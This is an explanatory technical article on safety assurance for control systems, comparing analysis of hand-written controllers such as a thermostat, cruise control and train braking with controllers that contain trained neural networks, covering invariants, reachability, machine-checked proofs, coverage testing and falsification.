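# Safety assurance of conventional and learning-enabled control systems: how the state space differs and what that means for analysis

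## State spaces and what a safety argument needs from them

A control system, such as a thermostat, cruise control or autopilot, measures something about the physical world and acts on it. Safety assurance is the work of gathering evidence that such a system will not do harm. Engineers have long done this by writing down the control law, modelling the physics, and then proving or testing that the two together remain safe. This method works best on a *conventional system*, one whose control law engineers wrote themselves. Many newer systems are *learning-enabled*, meaning that they contain a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. For these systems, the method tends to fail at one step or another, depending on the system.

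The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) built a research programme, Assured Autonomy, on this contrast. In *Assured Autonomy*, an August 2017 briefing for prospective bidders, programme manager Neema (2017) compared two braking systems. Engineers could provide safety assurance for manual brake-by-wire, where the driver presses a pedal and electronics carry the demand to the brakes. According to Neema, they could not do so for automatic collision-avoidance braking, which used a vision sensor, a trained neural network to interpret the images, and a controller that learned the dynamics of the system.

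The two braking systems illustrate the difference, but comparing them is no use as an experiment because too much changes at once. A machine takes over the driver's judgement of when to brake, a camera replaces the pedal as the input, a neural network interprets the images, and part of the controller adapts. The requirement also changes. The manual system has a short one, that brake force follows the pedal within some delay and tolerance, while the automatic system's requirement must define what counts as an obstacle. Hand-written vision software would need that definition too.

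Neema also gave numerical targets, on a slide he marked as an illustration. The starting point was analysis over ten or more dimensions (each dimension is one quantity the analysis has to track, such as a speed) with no learned components. By the third phase, due to end in 2022, he wanted 100 dimensions and four to six learned components of high complexity. He also wanted to reduce the number of physical trials, then 10,000 to 100,000 per system, to a thousandth of that.

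After the first phase of the Assured Autonomy programme, DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) described a small test aircraft that steered around an obstacle while taxiing and stopped when something obscured its camera, along with demonstrations on an off-road vehicle and an underwater one. The programme was still running in June 2022, according to DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), a call for proposals for a later programme. It credited Assured Autonomy with verification tools, monitoring tools and a framework for assurance cases, which are structured arguments from evidence to a safety claim. It also described two limits. When the tools exposed a defect in a network, the only repair was retraining, which might not remove the defect. *Runtime assurance*, in which a simple, verified monitor overrides an untrusted controller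 before the system can leave the recoverable states, kept vehicles safe but could step in so often that the mission failed. DARPA's undated *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* list a toolbox, a competition for verifying neural networks and a research community as outcomes. A final report with results against the 2017 targets does not seem to be public, so the figure of 100 dimensions is best read as a goal.

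### A thermostat

Suppose a thermostat measures the temperature of a room once a minute. It switches the heater on at 19 °C or below, switches it off at 21 °C or above, and leaves it as it was in between. Depending on the weather, the room gains 0.1 to 0.2 °C a minute with the heater on and loses 0 to 0.1 °C a minute with it off.

A *state* is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines what the system does next. At each reading, this system's state has two parts: the temperature, and whether the heater has been running. Temperature alone isn't enough, because a room at 20 °C is about to warm up only if the heater is on. The weather is an input rather than part of the state. The *state space* is the set of all states the system could be in, here every temperature paired with "on" or "off". Even this state space is infinite, because temperature varies continuously.

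The *reachable set* contains all states the system can get to from its permitted starting states. If the room starts between 19 and 21 °C, this thermostat never takes it to 25 °C, so the state of 25 °C with the heater off is in the state space but outside the reachable set.

An *invariant* is a condition that, once true, stays true however the system runs. "Between 18.9 and 21.2 °C" is an invariant of this system, and the proof has two cases:

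- The heater is off after a reading. Then the reading was above 19 °C, so a minute later the room is above 18.9 °C, and no warmer than before.
- The heater is on after a reading. Then the reading was below 21 °C, so a minute later the room is below 21.2 °C, and no colder than before.

If the requirement is that the room stay between 18 and 22 °C, the invariant excludes every unsafe state, which completes the safety proof. The two cases cover infinitely many states and an unlimited running time without simulation. The same kind of argument works for a rule for braking behind another car.

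Most systems are too complicated to analyse by hand, so analysts have a computer calculate the reachable set. The computer can rarely do this exactly, so it produces an *over-approximation*, a set certain to contain every state the system can reach and possibly some it cannot. According to Karsai's *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*, an account of Vanderbilt University's work in the DARPA programme, the system is safe if the over-approximation contains no unsafe states. If it does contain some, the test is inconclusive, because the system may never reach them.

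Analysis tools often represent sets of states as convex shapes, in which a straight line between any two members stays inside. Greg Zacharias, chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office, warned a panel recorded in ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021) of "huge non-convex state spaces" in autonomous systems. If a vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a convex shape that contains both routes also contains the obstacle, so the analysis raises a false alarm. Dividing the space into small cells avoids this problem, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 intervals per dimension, one dimension needs 100 cells, ten dimensions need 10²⁰ and a hundred need 10²⁰⁰. Analysts therefore avoid grids wherever they can use algebra instead, as they could for the thermostat.

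The distinction between open-loop and closed-loop properties will matter in nearly every case that follows. An *open-loop property* is a claim about one output of the controller, such as that the thermostat switches the heater on at 18 °C. A *closed-loop property* is a claim about how the controller and the physical system behave together over time, such as that the room never drops below 18 °C. If the heater is too weak for the house, the open-loop property holds but the closed-loop one fails. A closed-loop property can also hold when an open-loop one fails. If the thermostat wrongly leaves the heater off for one minute at 19 °C, the room cools by only a tenth of a degree and stays above 18 °C.

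### Enumerating, bounding, proving

A safety argument usually involves three tasks, and learning disturbs each in its own way.

Enumerating behaviours means covering everything the system can do. The thermostat has three temperature ranges and two heater settings, so six tests exercise the whole rule. Larger conventional programs have too many combinations for that, so developers use measures of coverage, such as the share of the code that their tests have run. DO-178, the aviation software standard, relies on measures of this kind. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) rejects such evidence for learned components, on the grounds that nothing in the code traces back to a requirement and structural coverage offers no assurance. The program that evaluates a network is a few loops of multiplication and addition, and a single input runs through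 nearly all of it, so one test can achieve nearly full coverage without showing how the network behaves on other inputs. On the panel that ARLIS recorded, Neema called classical coverage "meaningless" for these systems. Engineers can still use *falsification*, an automated search for an input that makes the system break a requirement. Finding such an input proves that the system can break the requirement, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

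Bounding errors means limiting how wrong each part can be and following that limit through the loop. If the thermometer can be off by 0.5 °C either way, the same two-case proof gives a band from 18.4 to 21.7 °C, which still meets the requirement. If it can be off by 1 °C, the band widens to 17.9 to 22.2 °C and the requirement fails. A thermometer's data sheet gives such a limit for its whole working range. For a trained network, developers usually have an error rate on a set of test examples, which does not limit the error on the next input. In slides for the same panel, Neema warned that undefined behaviour lies around the regions where behaviour is well defined.

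Finally, establishing a safety property requires a *specification*, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to test or prove against, such as "between 18 and 22 °C". For learned components, Neema summarised the situation as "Data is the specification!" Developers train a network to recognise pedestrians largely because they cannot write a rule for recognising one, and without that rule they can only check the network against more examples.

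The difficulty remained after the DARPA programme was due to end. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania. According to the report, control engineers have traditionally understood safety as forward invariance of a safe set, which is the technical term for the thermostat's invariant. Learned vision systems and controllers challenge that idea because they are hard to verify formally. The participants found no easy substitute. Testing gives no formal guarantee, and verification scales poorly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. A monitor that checks the system during operation usually has no correct answer to compare with.

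### A frozen network adds no state

A network of the most common kind may have millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but these do not give the system a state space with millions of dimensions.

A *frozen component* is a learned component whose parameters no longer change once it is in service. A feed-forward network is one whose output depends only on its current input. A network that is both is a fixed function, which we can call *F*. Let *s* be the state of the physical system, *d* the disturbances from outside and *n* the conditions that affect the sensor. The sensor turns *s* and *n* into a reading *h(s, n)*, the network turns the reading into an action, and physics does the rest:

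$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\; F(h(s_t, n_t)),\; d_t\big)$$

The parameters are constants in *F*, just as 19 and 21 are constants in the thermostat's rule. Knowing *s* and the future inputs is enough to work out what happens next, so *s* is still the whole state. Neema set separate targets for the number of dimensions and the number of learned components.

Karsai also treats networks this way, computing the set of outputs that *F* can produce from a given set of inputs. His group applied the method to VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The inputs were an original image plus an adversarial noise pattern scaled by a factor of at most 2 × 10⁻⁸. In 574 seconds on one processor core, the tool verified that the classification was robust over that set. So a proof is possible even for a huge network, but this one covered a tiny set of inputs and an open-loop property. For closed-loop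 properties, the group's tools alternate between the controller and the physical system, one control period at a time, for a fixed number of periods. Unlike an invariant, the result holds only for those periods.

The map from input to action does grow more complex. The thermostat's rule has two thresholds, and the proof used both, but a trained network has no such short list of cases. Often the set of inputs grows as well. Suppose a camera replaces the thermometer. A grey-scale image of 200 by 200 pixels with 256 shades has 256⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values, which is a number with more than 96,000 digits. The room still has a temperature and a heater setting, but the image also depends on sunlight, furniture and dirt on the lens. These factors all belong to *n*, and nobody has listed them.

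Some learned components do add state. A recurrent network carries numbers forward from one step to the next, and each number adds a dimension to the state space. *Online learning* changes a component's parameters while the system is in service. The next action then depends on their current values, so the parameters are also part of the state. According to DARPA's public page for its *Assured Autonomy* programme, existing assurance methods assume that a system stops learning once deployed. The page's definition of a learned component includes both those with fixed parameters and those that keep changing, which may partly explain why people confuse the two.

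The cases ahead involve five changes, separately or together. Each has a thermostat version.

| Change | In the thermostat | Effect on the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted control law | A network trained on past switching decisions replaces the two thresholds | Same state, more complicated map from input to action |
| High-dimensional input | A camera replaces the thermometer | Same physical state, vastly more possible inputs |
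| Parameters that become state | The thermostat retunes itself as it runs | One new dimension for every adjustable parameter |
| Open environment | It must work in any building, whatever the occupants do | No complete list of what can affect the next state |
| Open-ended actions | It can write to the landlord or order a new boiler | No fixed list of actions, or of the states they lead to |

### From the model to the room

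The thermostat proof was about a model, so it can remain valid while the real room gets cold. For example, if someone opens a window in January, the room may lose heat even with the heater on.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the connection into a formula:

$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \;\land\; (u \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G)$$

Here *m* is the model and *x* is the material engineers used at design time, such as training data. The real system is *w*, its environment is *e*, *u* stands for all four, and ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model satisfies the guarantee *Ĝ*, and the assumptions *A* hold for this pairing of model and reality, then the real system satisfies the corresponding guarantee *G*. For the thermostat, *A* includes the stated rates of heating and cooling, and the claim that nothing else about the room, such as warmth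 stored in the walls, affects what happens in the next minute.

When *A* is false, no conclusion follows from the formula, and the room might still stay warm by luck. Li and colleagues define an assumption as a necessary condition for the guarantee, but in the formula the assumptions and the proof about the model are together only sufficient.

A system's *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which its makers intend it to work, includes many of the assumptions about its surroundings. Learned components also require the assumption that there is no *distribution shift*, which is a difference between the data used to train or test a component and the data it receives in service. This assumption covers all four parts of the formula, and statistical tests can refute it.

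Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024 to find out which assumptions researchers state. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labelled them by hand, often with several labels each. Safety was the most common guarantee, at 27% of the labels. Among the assumptions, 53.8% of the labels concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share under safety guarantees than under guarantees of performance or feasibility. One would hope for the reverse, since unsafe behaviour often starts with a missed obstacle. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare and typically described properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Many safety guarantees held only when the system started in a declared set of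 states.

A sensing assumption can be easy to state properly. The survey's example is a safety proof by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay that assumes at most *k* measurements are missing in any window of *m*. If the thermostat misses at most three readings in any ten, and the heater is left as it was after each miss, the room stays between 18.6 and 21.8 °C.

Where a fixed limit is out of reach, Li and colleagues recommend stating two probabilities:

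$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\Pr_{\Omega}[\text{guarantee}] \geq 1-\alpha\right] \geq 1-\delta$$

The inner probability is over runs of the system in service, and the outer one is over data collection. With α at 0.001 and δ at 0.05, the claim is that if engineers repeated the data collection many times, at least 95% of the repeats would produce a system that meets its guarantee on at least 99.9% of runs. This claim is weaker than an invariant, and it still depends on the runs in service coming from the specified distribution.

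The survey's percentages need some caution because, as it acknowledges, its broad label for abstractions may include assumptions about sensing or networks, its selection probably over-represents modelling and verification papers, and page limits may explain why some papers do not state their assumptions. Engineers may well test perception assumptions that go unreported. But a reader who has only the paper cannot check whether *A* holds for their own vehicle, and without that check they can apply the proof only to the model.

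## A conventional case: keeping a safe distance by braking

A vehicle is driving straight towards a fixed obstacle, and a computer controls its engine and brakes. The state consists of two numbers, the gap *g* to the obstacle and the speed *v*. The brakes slow the vehicle at a rate of at least *b*, the engine accelerates it at a rate of at most *A*, and the computer takes a new reading at least every *e* seconds. The vehicle never reverses. The gap must never reach zero.

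From speed *v*, a vehicle braking at *b* needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) and 6 m/s², that is 75 m. Whatever is left of the gap after subtracting this distance is the margin *m*:

$$m = g - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

"The margin is positive" is a good candidate for an invariant. A stopping distance is never negative, so a positive margin means a positive gap and therefore no collision. The remaining task is to find a control rule that keeps the margin positive.

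If the vehicle accelerates at *a* (negative when braking), the gap shrinks by *v* metres per second while the stopping distance grows by *va*/*b* metres per second. The margin therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -v\left(1 + \frac{a}{b}\right)$$

Braking at exactly *b* makes this zero. The gap and the stopping distance shrink together, so a braking vehicle keeps whatever margin it had, and harder braking adds to it. The rule can always allow braking. Coasting and accelerating use up margin, and full acceleration uses it fastest. Up to *e* seconds may pass before the next reading, and in that time the vehicle covers at most *ev* + *Ae*²/2 metres. Multiplying this distance by (1 + *A*/*b*) gives the most margin it can lose. The computer may therefore choose any acceleration up to *A* if

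$$g > \frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A e^2}{2} + e v\right)$$

and otherwise it must brake. With *A* at 2 m/s² and *e* at 0.1 s, the second part comes to 4.0 m, so the vehicle needs a gap of 79.0 m to keep its freedom at 30 m/s.

The controller checks the long inequality at each reading, and the vehicle can still be safe when the inequality is false. For example, at 30 m/s with a gap of 76 m, the inequality is false, so the controller brakes and the vehicle stops with 1 m of the gap left. The invariant is the shorter condition, *g* > *v*²/(2*b*), which stays true throughout.

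The vehicle also has to start with a positive margin. If it is travelling at 30 m/s when its sensor first detects the obstacle 60 m away, and its brakes deliver only 6 m/s², it will hit the obstacle at 13.4 m/s or more, however quickly the computer reacts.

### Carrying errors through the rule

The analysis so far has assumed perfect readings. Suppose instead that the measured gap can be wrong by 1 m and the measured speed by 0.5 m/s. When the measured speed is 30 m/s, the worst case is that the vehicle is travelling at 30.5 m/s and the true gap is 1 m shorter than measured. The test requires 81.6 m at 30.5 m/s, so the measured gap must be at least 82.6 m. The rest of the proof is unchanged, because the true gap is then at least the 81.6 m required.

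Other uncertainties also affect the required gap through one of the symbols. The table shows this gap at a measured speed of 30 m/s when one factor changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Gap required |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0 m |
| Sensor errors of 1 m and 0.5 m/s | 82.6 m |
| Downhill slope of 5%, which adds about 0.5 m/s² to *A* and takes it from *b* | 86.2 m |
| Brakes deliver 5 m/s² | 94.2 m |
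| A reading once a second | 116.3 m |
| Brakes deliver 3 m/s², because one of two equal circuits has failed | 155.0 m |

Braking strength has the largest effect here and is hard to know in advance, since it depends on tyres, load and the road surface. The reading interval involves a trade-off, which *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) studies for cars that exchange data by radio. A controller that waits longer for an update is more likely to receive one, but it must limit its acceleration more strictly to stay safe in the meantime.

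### One inequality or half a billion cells

Each step of the derivation holds for any speed *v* ≥ 0 and any gap *g*, so it covers every point in a continuous plane of states. A parabola bounds the set of states with a positive margin, and proving safety means showing that no action the controller allows can take the vehicle across that boundary.

Since *b*, *A* and *e* are symbols too, the proof also covers every vehicle that fits the description. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) notes a practical advantage of this, which is that a proof of one model can support the safety argument for many concrete implementations. The paper also compares several designs for the decision logic of a car that stays in its lane, and finds through attempted proofs that small changes to the logic create dangerous edge cases.

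An analyst could also check much of this by brute force. If a moving car replaces the obstacle, the analyst has to track the gap and the two speeds. Gaps up to 200 m in steps of 0.1 m give 2,000 intervals, and speeds up to 50 m/s in steps of 0.1 m/s give 500 intervals for each car. That makes 2,000 × 500 × 500 = 5 × 10⁸ cells, which a computer checking a million cells a second would finish in under nine minutes.

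Enumeration is possible here, but it gives less than the algebra. One pass covers a single choice of *b*, *A* and *e*, and trying 20 values of each would take about 46 days. The grid also loses precision, because the analysis must follow the whole of each cell and round outwards to be certain of covering everything. A stop from 30 m/s takes five seconds, or 50 readings, and rounding the gap by up to one cell each time could add 5 m to the required distance. The algebra has no such loss, because it shows that the margin stays exactly constant under braking.

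### Machine-checked proofs for cars

Longer models leave more room for mistakes in the algebra, so researchers have a computer check it. They write the model in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions such as switching from acceleration to braking. In this language the claim about the vehicle is

$$m > 0 \;\rightarrow\; [(\text{control};\ \text{motion})^*]\; g > 0$$

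The star means "repeated any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The proof has to show that the invariant holds at the start, that one round of control and motion preserves it, and that it implies *g* > 0. The theorem provers for this logic, KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X, check each step. KeYmaera includes procedures that search for an invariant, but they "may fail in practice", according to *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014), so someone may still have to think of one.

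Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, used an extension of this logic to prove that cars on a highway do not collide. They started with two cars in one lane. The leader can brake or accelerate however it likes within physical limits, and the follower has to cope. Because real brakes differ, the model gives every car a braking power somewhere between a minimum *b* and a maximum *B*. The follower may accelerate only if

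$$x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A e^2}{2} + e v_f\right) < x_l + \frac{v_l^2}{2B}$$

where *x* is position, and *f* and *l* stand for follower and leader. With a stationary leader this is the test derived above. With a moving one, the follower gets credit for the distance the leader will cover while stopping, calculated as if the leader had the best brakes allowed and the follower the worst. If both cars are doing 30 m/s and both brake at exactly 6 m/s², a gap of 4.0 m is enough. If the leader might manage 8 m/s², the follower needs 22.8 m.

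The model does not specify a cruise-control algorithm. When the test passes, the follower may pick any acceleration within its physical limits, and the proof covers every choice. A manufacturer can therefore tune for comfort or fuel economy within those limits without a new proof. Engineers can also use such an inequality to monitor an unverified controller.

Two cars are an easy case compared with traffic. Loos and colleagues describe two vehicles changing lanes at the same moment, one in front of a third car and one behind it. The car in the middle receives a request to slow down and another to speed up, although each manoeuvre looks safe by itself. To rule out such combinations, they built the proof in layers:

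- For a single lane with any finite number of cars, they proved that if each car is safely behind the next, it is also safely behind all the cars further ahead. Reaction delays therefore do not build up along a queue into a crash.
- They then let cars appear in the lane and disappear from it. A car may appear only where it has a safe distance to the car in front and leaves one for the car behind.
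- Finally, they put any number of lanes side by side and treated a lane change as an appearance in one lane followed by a disappearance from the other. In between, the car occupies both.

Each new car adds its own position, speed and acceleration, so the full state space has no fixed number of dimensions and no grid could cover it. The layered proof can cover it because the detailed physics appears only in the argument about two cars.

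Loos and colleagues assumed that lanes are straight, that accelerations take effect the instant a controller sets them, and that each car receives accurate data at least every *e* seconds and can identify the car directly ahead. They left sensor inaccuracy, curved lanes and clock synchronisation to future work. They also modelled cars as having no length, although adding the length to the follower's position fixes that. The model can include a steel plate in the road or a pedestrian only if someone represents it as a car.

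### The same rule for trains

Platzer and Quesel (2009), in *European Train Control System*, had already proved almost the same inequality for railways. They studied the planned third level of the European system, in which a radio control centre grants each train a stretch of track called a movement authority. A train must slow to a permitted speed *d* by the end of its authority. It has to start braking when the distance left falls to

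$$\frac{v^2 - d^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A e^2}{2} + e v\right)$$

If *d* is zero, the end of the authority acts like the fixed obstacle.

Platzer and Quesel's first model followed the official informal specification and was unsafe, because the specification did not state the conditions on braking points and authorities. They found the missing conditions by analysing the uncontrolled train first and then adding one part of the controller at a time. They proved that the braking condition is both necessary and sufficient, so within the model any smaller distance allows a violation.

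They also found that the radio centre needs a rule that works whatever a train's current speed, because its information about trains may be late or incomplete. If a train must stop at the end of its authority, a new authority that also requires a stop may move the end forward but never back. Separate emergency messages make the train brake at once.

A controller that never lets a train move would pass any test of collision safety. To rule this out, Platzer and Quesel proved that a train can reach any point on the track if the centre grants it suitable authorities. They also extended the safety proof to a standard speed controller and to bounded disturbances such as wind and friction.

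Trains are harder to stop than this model implies. In *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) used the US regulator's model of a freight train, which includes slopes, curves, rolling and air resistance, and the time air pressure takes to travel along the brake pipes. They noted that earlier proofs of train motion each left out at least two of these effects and so did not apply to most real situations. A controller proved safe in a model that ignores slopes or the gradual build-up of braking can be unsafe on real track.

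Their simplest controller cautiously assumes the steepest permitted downhill slope everywhere and no help from the air brakes or resistance. Its stopping formula has the same form as the vehicle's, with the slope added to *A* and subtracted from *b*. With this controller, trains brake earlier than they need to, which wastes track capacity. Kabra and colleagues then improved the estimate by accounting first for limits on how quickly the slope can change, then for the behaviour of the air brakes, and then for resistance. Each improvement made the proof longer. One part of the proof for the controller that uses the air brakes needs an invariant made up of 14 formulas.

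These proofs assume only limits on the track's slope and curvature, so they also cover tracks that nobody had specified when the proofs were written. The train receives its track map in service.

### Checking the program

A proof about the braking rule doesn't show that the program in the vehicle follows it. In civil aviation, developers address this partly by tracing requirements. As Goodloe describes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, they refine each requirement into a more detailed one until it becomes code, and have to show the link at every step. For the vehicle, the top requirement is not to hit the obstacle. Below that is the gap test, then a requirement to evaluate the formula every 0.1 s with stated units and rounding, and then the lines of code that do so. A reviewer can follow these links in either direction. If some code doesn't trace back to a requirement,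 the reviewer has to ask why it is there.

A second document, the fault model, lists the failures that the system must survive. These failures can change the numbers in the proof. If the list includes the loss of one of two equal brake circuits, the designers must plan for the 155 m gap in the earlier table. Redundancy can often handle other faults. With three distance sensors and at most one faulty, the middle reading always equals a correct reading or lies between two of them, so the 1 m error bound still holds. This argument fails if two sensors are faulty at once, so the fault model must state whether the designers assumed at most one faulty sensor.

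Programming rules also help. Goodloe notes that safety-critical code usually avoids recursion and does not request new memory while running. These restrictions make programming less convenient, but they keep the program's time and memory use within known limits.

For tests of the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C, the current version of DO-178, asks for *modified condition/decision coverage*. A condition is a single true-or-false test, and a decision combines conditions into one outcome. The tests must use every entry and exit point in the program and make every condition and every decision come out both true and false. They must also show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision by itself. Suppose the program brakes if the gap is too small and the vehicle is moving, or if an emergency message has arrived. Four tests are enough:

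| Test | Gap too small | Moving | Emergency message | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gap, and their outcomes differ. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for motion, and of tests 3 and 4 for the message. Three conditions have only eight combinations, so the reduction in tests is small here. But each added condition doubles the number of combinations and usually adds only about one test. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations and may need only 11 tests.

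The four tests would catch a programmer who wrote "or" in place of "and" between the first two conditions, because the program would then apply the brakes in test 2. They could easily miss a mistake in the arithmetic. Suppose the programmer compares the gap with *v*²/(2*b*) and forgets the allowance for reaction time. If the testers used gaps of 50 m and 200 m, the program still passes all four tests, but at 30 m/s and a gap of 77 m the vehicle may accelerate when it ought to brake. A test at 77 m would find the error. The testers know to try it because the requirement contains the formula, which they can use to calculate where the boundary is and what the right answer is on each side.

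### Limits of conventional analysis

The braking problem is easier to analyze than most. Reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every hybrid system and every unsafe state, whether the system can reach that state. A hybrid system can store a whole number *n* in a continuous quantity, for instance as 2⁻ⁿ, and add or subtract one by halving or doubling it. With two such counters and a set of discrete modes, it can imitate any computer program. An algorithm for reachability could therefore determine whether any given program eventually halts, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

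Undecidability rules out a universal tool, but a particular system can still be proved safe, as the cars and trains show. Kabra and colleagues faced a related problem because, even without air brakes, the exact stopping distance of their train involves the tangent function, and arithmetic with such functions is undecidable in general. They replaced the exact solution with polynomials that they could prove were safe to use, though these cause some early braking.

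Ordinary software also has enormous state spaces. Ten 32-bit integers have 2³²⁰ possible combinations of values, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, compared with half a billion cells in the braking grid. When two programs of ten steps each run at the same time, their steps can interleave in 184,756 orders. With three such programs, there are more than five trillion. Computer scientists call this growth "state explosion", and it made hand-written programs hard to verify long before anyone tried to verify neural networks.

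Conventional and learned systems therefore differ partly in degree and partly in structure. The engineers who wrote the braking rule could choose one that was easy to prove safe, and could replace any part that was too complicated with a simpler, more cautious one. A single quantity, the margin, captures everything about the state that matters for a collision. Training a neural network to do the same job does not provide such a quantity for its output.

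Like the thermostat's proof, the braking proof holds only for the model. If a controller assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s² but worn brakes deliver only 5 m/s², a vehicle that starts braking at 30 m/s with 79 m left hits the obstacle at about 10.5 m/s, or 38 km/h. One remedy is to monitor the model's assumptions while the system runs. KeYmaera X can generate such monitors from a proof, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains.

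Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, measured how often working software meets the conditions of such a model. Autoware is an open-source platform for self-driving cars. The part Ishii studied uses hand-written control laws to steer the car and set its speed along a planned route. He proved that a simplified model keeps to its path within a tolerance, can reach its target point, and has the right speed if it does. He then ran the actual code in two simulators, cut the logs into short stretches that each ended at a target point, and checked every stretch against the model's conditions.

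With tolerances of 0.2 m for position and 0.8 m/s for speed, 83.9% of the stretches in the simpler simulator and 77.3% in the more detailed one met all the conditions. Every stretch that met them reached the target, so the model was reliable where it applied. The proof gives no assurance for the remaining 16.1% and 22.7%. Tightening the position tolerance to 0.05 m reduced the shares that met the conditions to 63.9% and 43.7%.

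Some of the violations occurred because acceleration exceeded the model's limit. Ishii had set the controller to command no more than 1 m/s² in either direction and allowed 1.5 in the model as a safety margin, but the logs contained values up to 2.5. In 7 of the 163 driving tasks in the simpler simulator and 19 in the more detailed one, planning or control failed and the software produced no log to check, so the percentages exclude those tasks.

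## The same controllers rebuilt with neural networks

In the simplest kind of learning-enabled system, a trained network replaces the written control law, while the physical system, the measurements and the requirements stay the same. Any new difficulty in the analysis therefore comes from the network. If the network is feed-forward and its weights are frozen, it adds no state variables.

*Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) compares eight systems, each with a conventional version and a neural-network version. The models are in Simulink, a graphical environment where engineers build a system by connecting blocks such as adders, delays and integrators. Five of the conventional controllers use model predictive control, which works out at each step which actions would give the best result over the next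 few seconds. The other three use PID control or a close variant. PID control responds to the current error, its running total and its rate of change. The neural-network controllers were trained with deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

| System | Blocks, conventional | Blocks, learned |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 390 | 591 |
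| Engine fuel control | 302 | 426 |
| Lane keeping | 604 | 210 |
| Rocket landing | 168 | 252 |
| Steam condenser | 61 | 215 |
| Wind turbine | 175 | 350 |
| Automatic parking | 260 | 458 |
| Chemical reactor | 350 | 291 |

Six of the learned versions are larger than the conventional ones and two are smaller. The average rises from 288.75 to 349.13 blocks, an increase of 20.9%, but the paper reports 29.2%. Its abstract also overstates the increases in blocks with a core function (25.7%, when the paper's averages give 21.5%) and in connections (20.5% instead of 13.8%).

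Block count is a poor measure of how complicated the control law has become. A network with a hundred neurons and one with a hundred thousand can take up the same number of blocks, because the parameters are numbers stored inside the blocks.

### Fewer violations

To compare how the two versions behave, Yusuf and Gaaloul used falsification. Their tool, S-TaLiRo, generates an input signal, simulates the system's response, and checks the response against a requirement written as a formula about signals over time. For the steam condenser, the pressure *p* must stay between 87 and 87.5 Pa from second 30 to second 35. Tools of this kind calculate a score as well as a verdict, here

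$$\rho = \min_{30 \le t \le 35} \; \min\big(p(t) - 87,\;\; 87.5 - p(t)\big)$$

A negative score means a violation, and a small positive score means a near miss. The search repeatedly modifies low-scoring inputs to try to bring the score below zero.

The experiment covered eight requirements on three of the systems, with 30 searches per requirement and at most 300 simulations per search. On average, 26.25 of the 30 searches found a violation in the conventional versions, compared with 18.25 in the learned versions. In a second experiment, on only the steam condenser, the search took an average of 0.2 s to find a violation in the conventional controller and 73.9 s in the learned ones, which were trained with four different algorithms.

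The paper gives two different counts of the requirements the tool managed to violate. In the text, the counts are seven of eight for the conventional versions and five for the learned ones, but in a table they are eight and six. The averages fit the text. The conventional average of 26.25 over eight requirements means 210 successful searches, which matches seven requirements violated every time. The learned average of 18.25 means 146. The learned steam condenser accounts for 26 of those, if the result from the second experiment for the same training algorithm carries over, and the remaining 120 match four requirements violated every time. Other combinations give the same totals, but if this one is correct, nearly the whole difference between the versions comes from two requirements that the search never violated in the learned systems.

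Fewer violations could mean that the learned controllers are safer or that the search works less well on them. Yusuf and Gaaloul lean towards the second explanation and call for adapted verification methods, but their steam condenser results suggest the first. A 73.9 s search with at most 300 simulations takes about a quarter of a second or more per simulation. If the conventional model runs at a similar speed, a search that ends after 0.2 s has tried only one input. So the conventional controller apparently fails to keep the pressure in the required band on almost any input, and the learned controllers fail less often. The learned controllers are still unsafe by this requirement, since 104 of the 120 searches on them found a violation.

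For the requirements that the search never broke, both explanations remain open. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021), whose benchmark supplied the models, found in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* that learned controllers do not always outperform conventional ones, and that existing falsification tools are not effective enough on systems that contain learned controllers. One possible reason is that the search needs a score that changes with the input. If a network holds its output at the limit over a wide range of states, many inputs get nearly the same score, which gives the search little guidance. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) describes a search aided by a simpler program that stands in for the controller, and reports only a few earlier attempts to design falsification methods for such systems.

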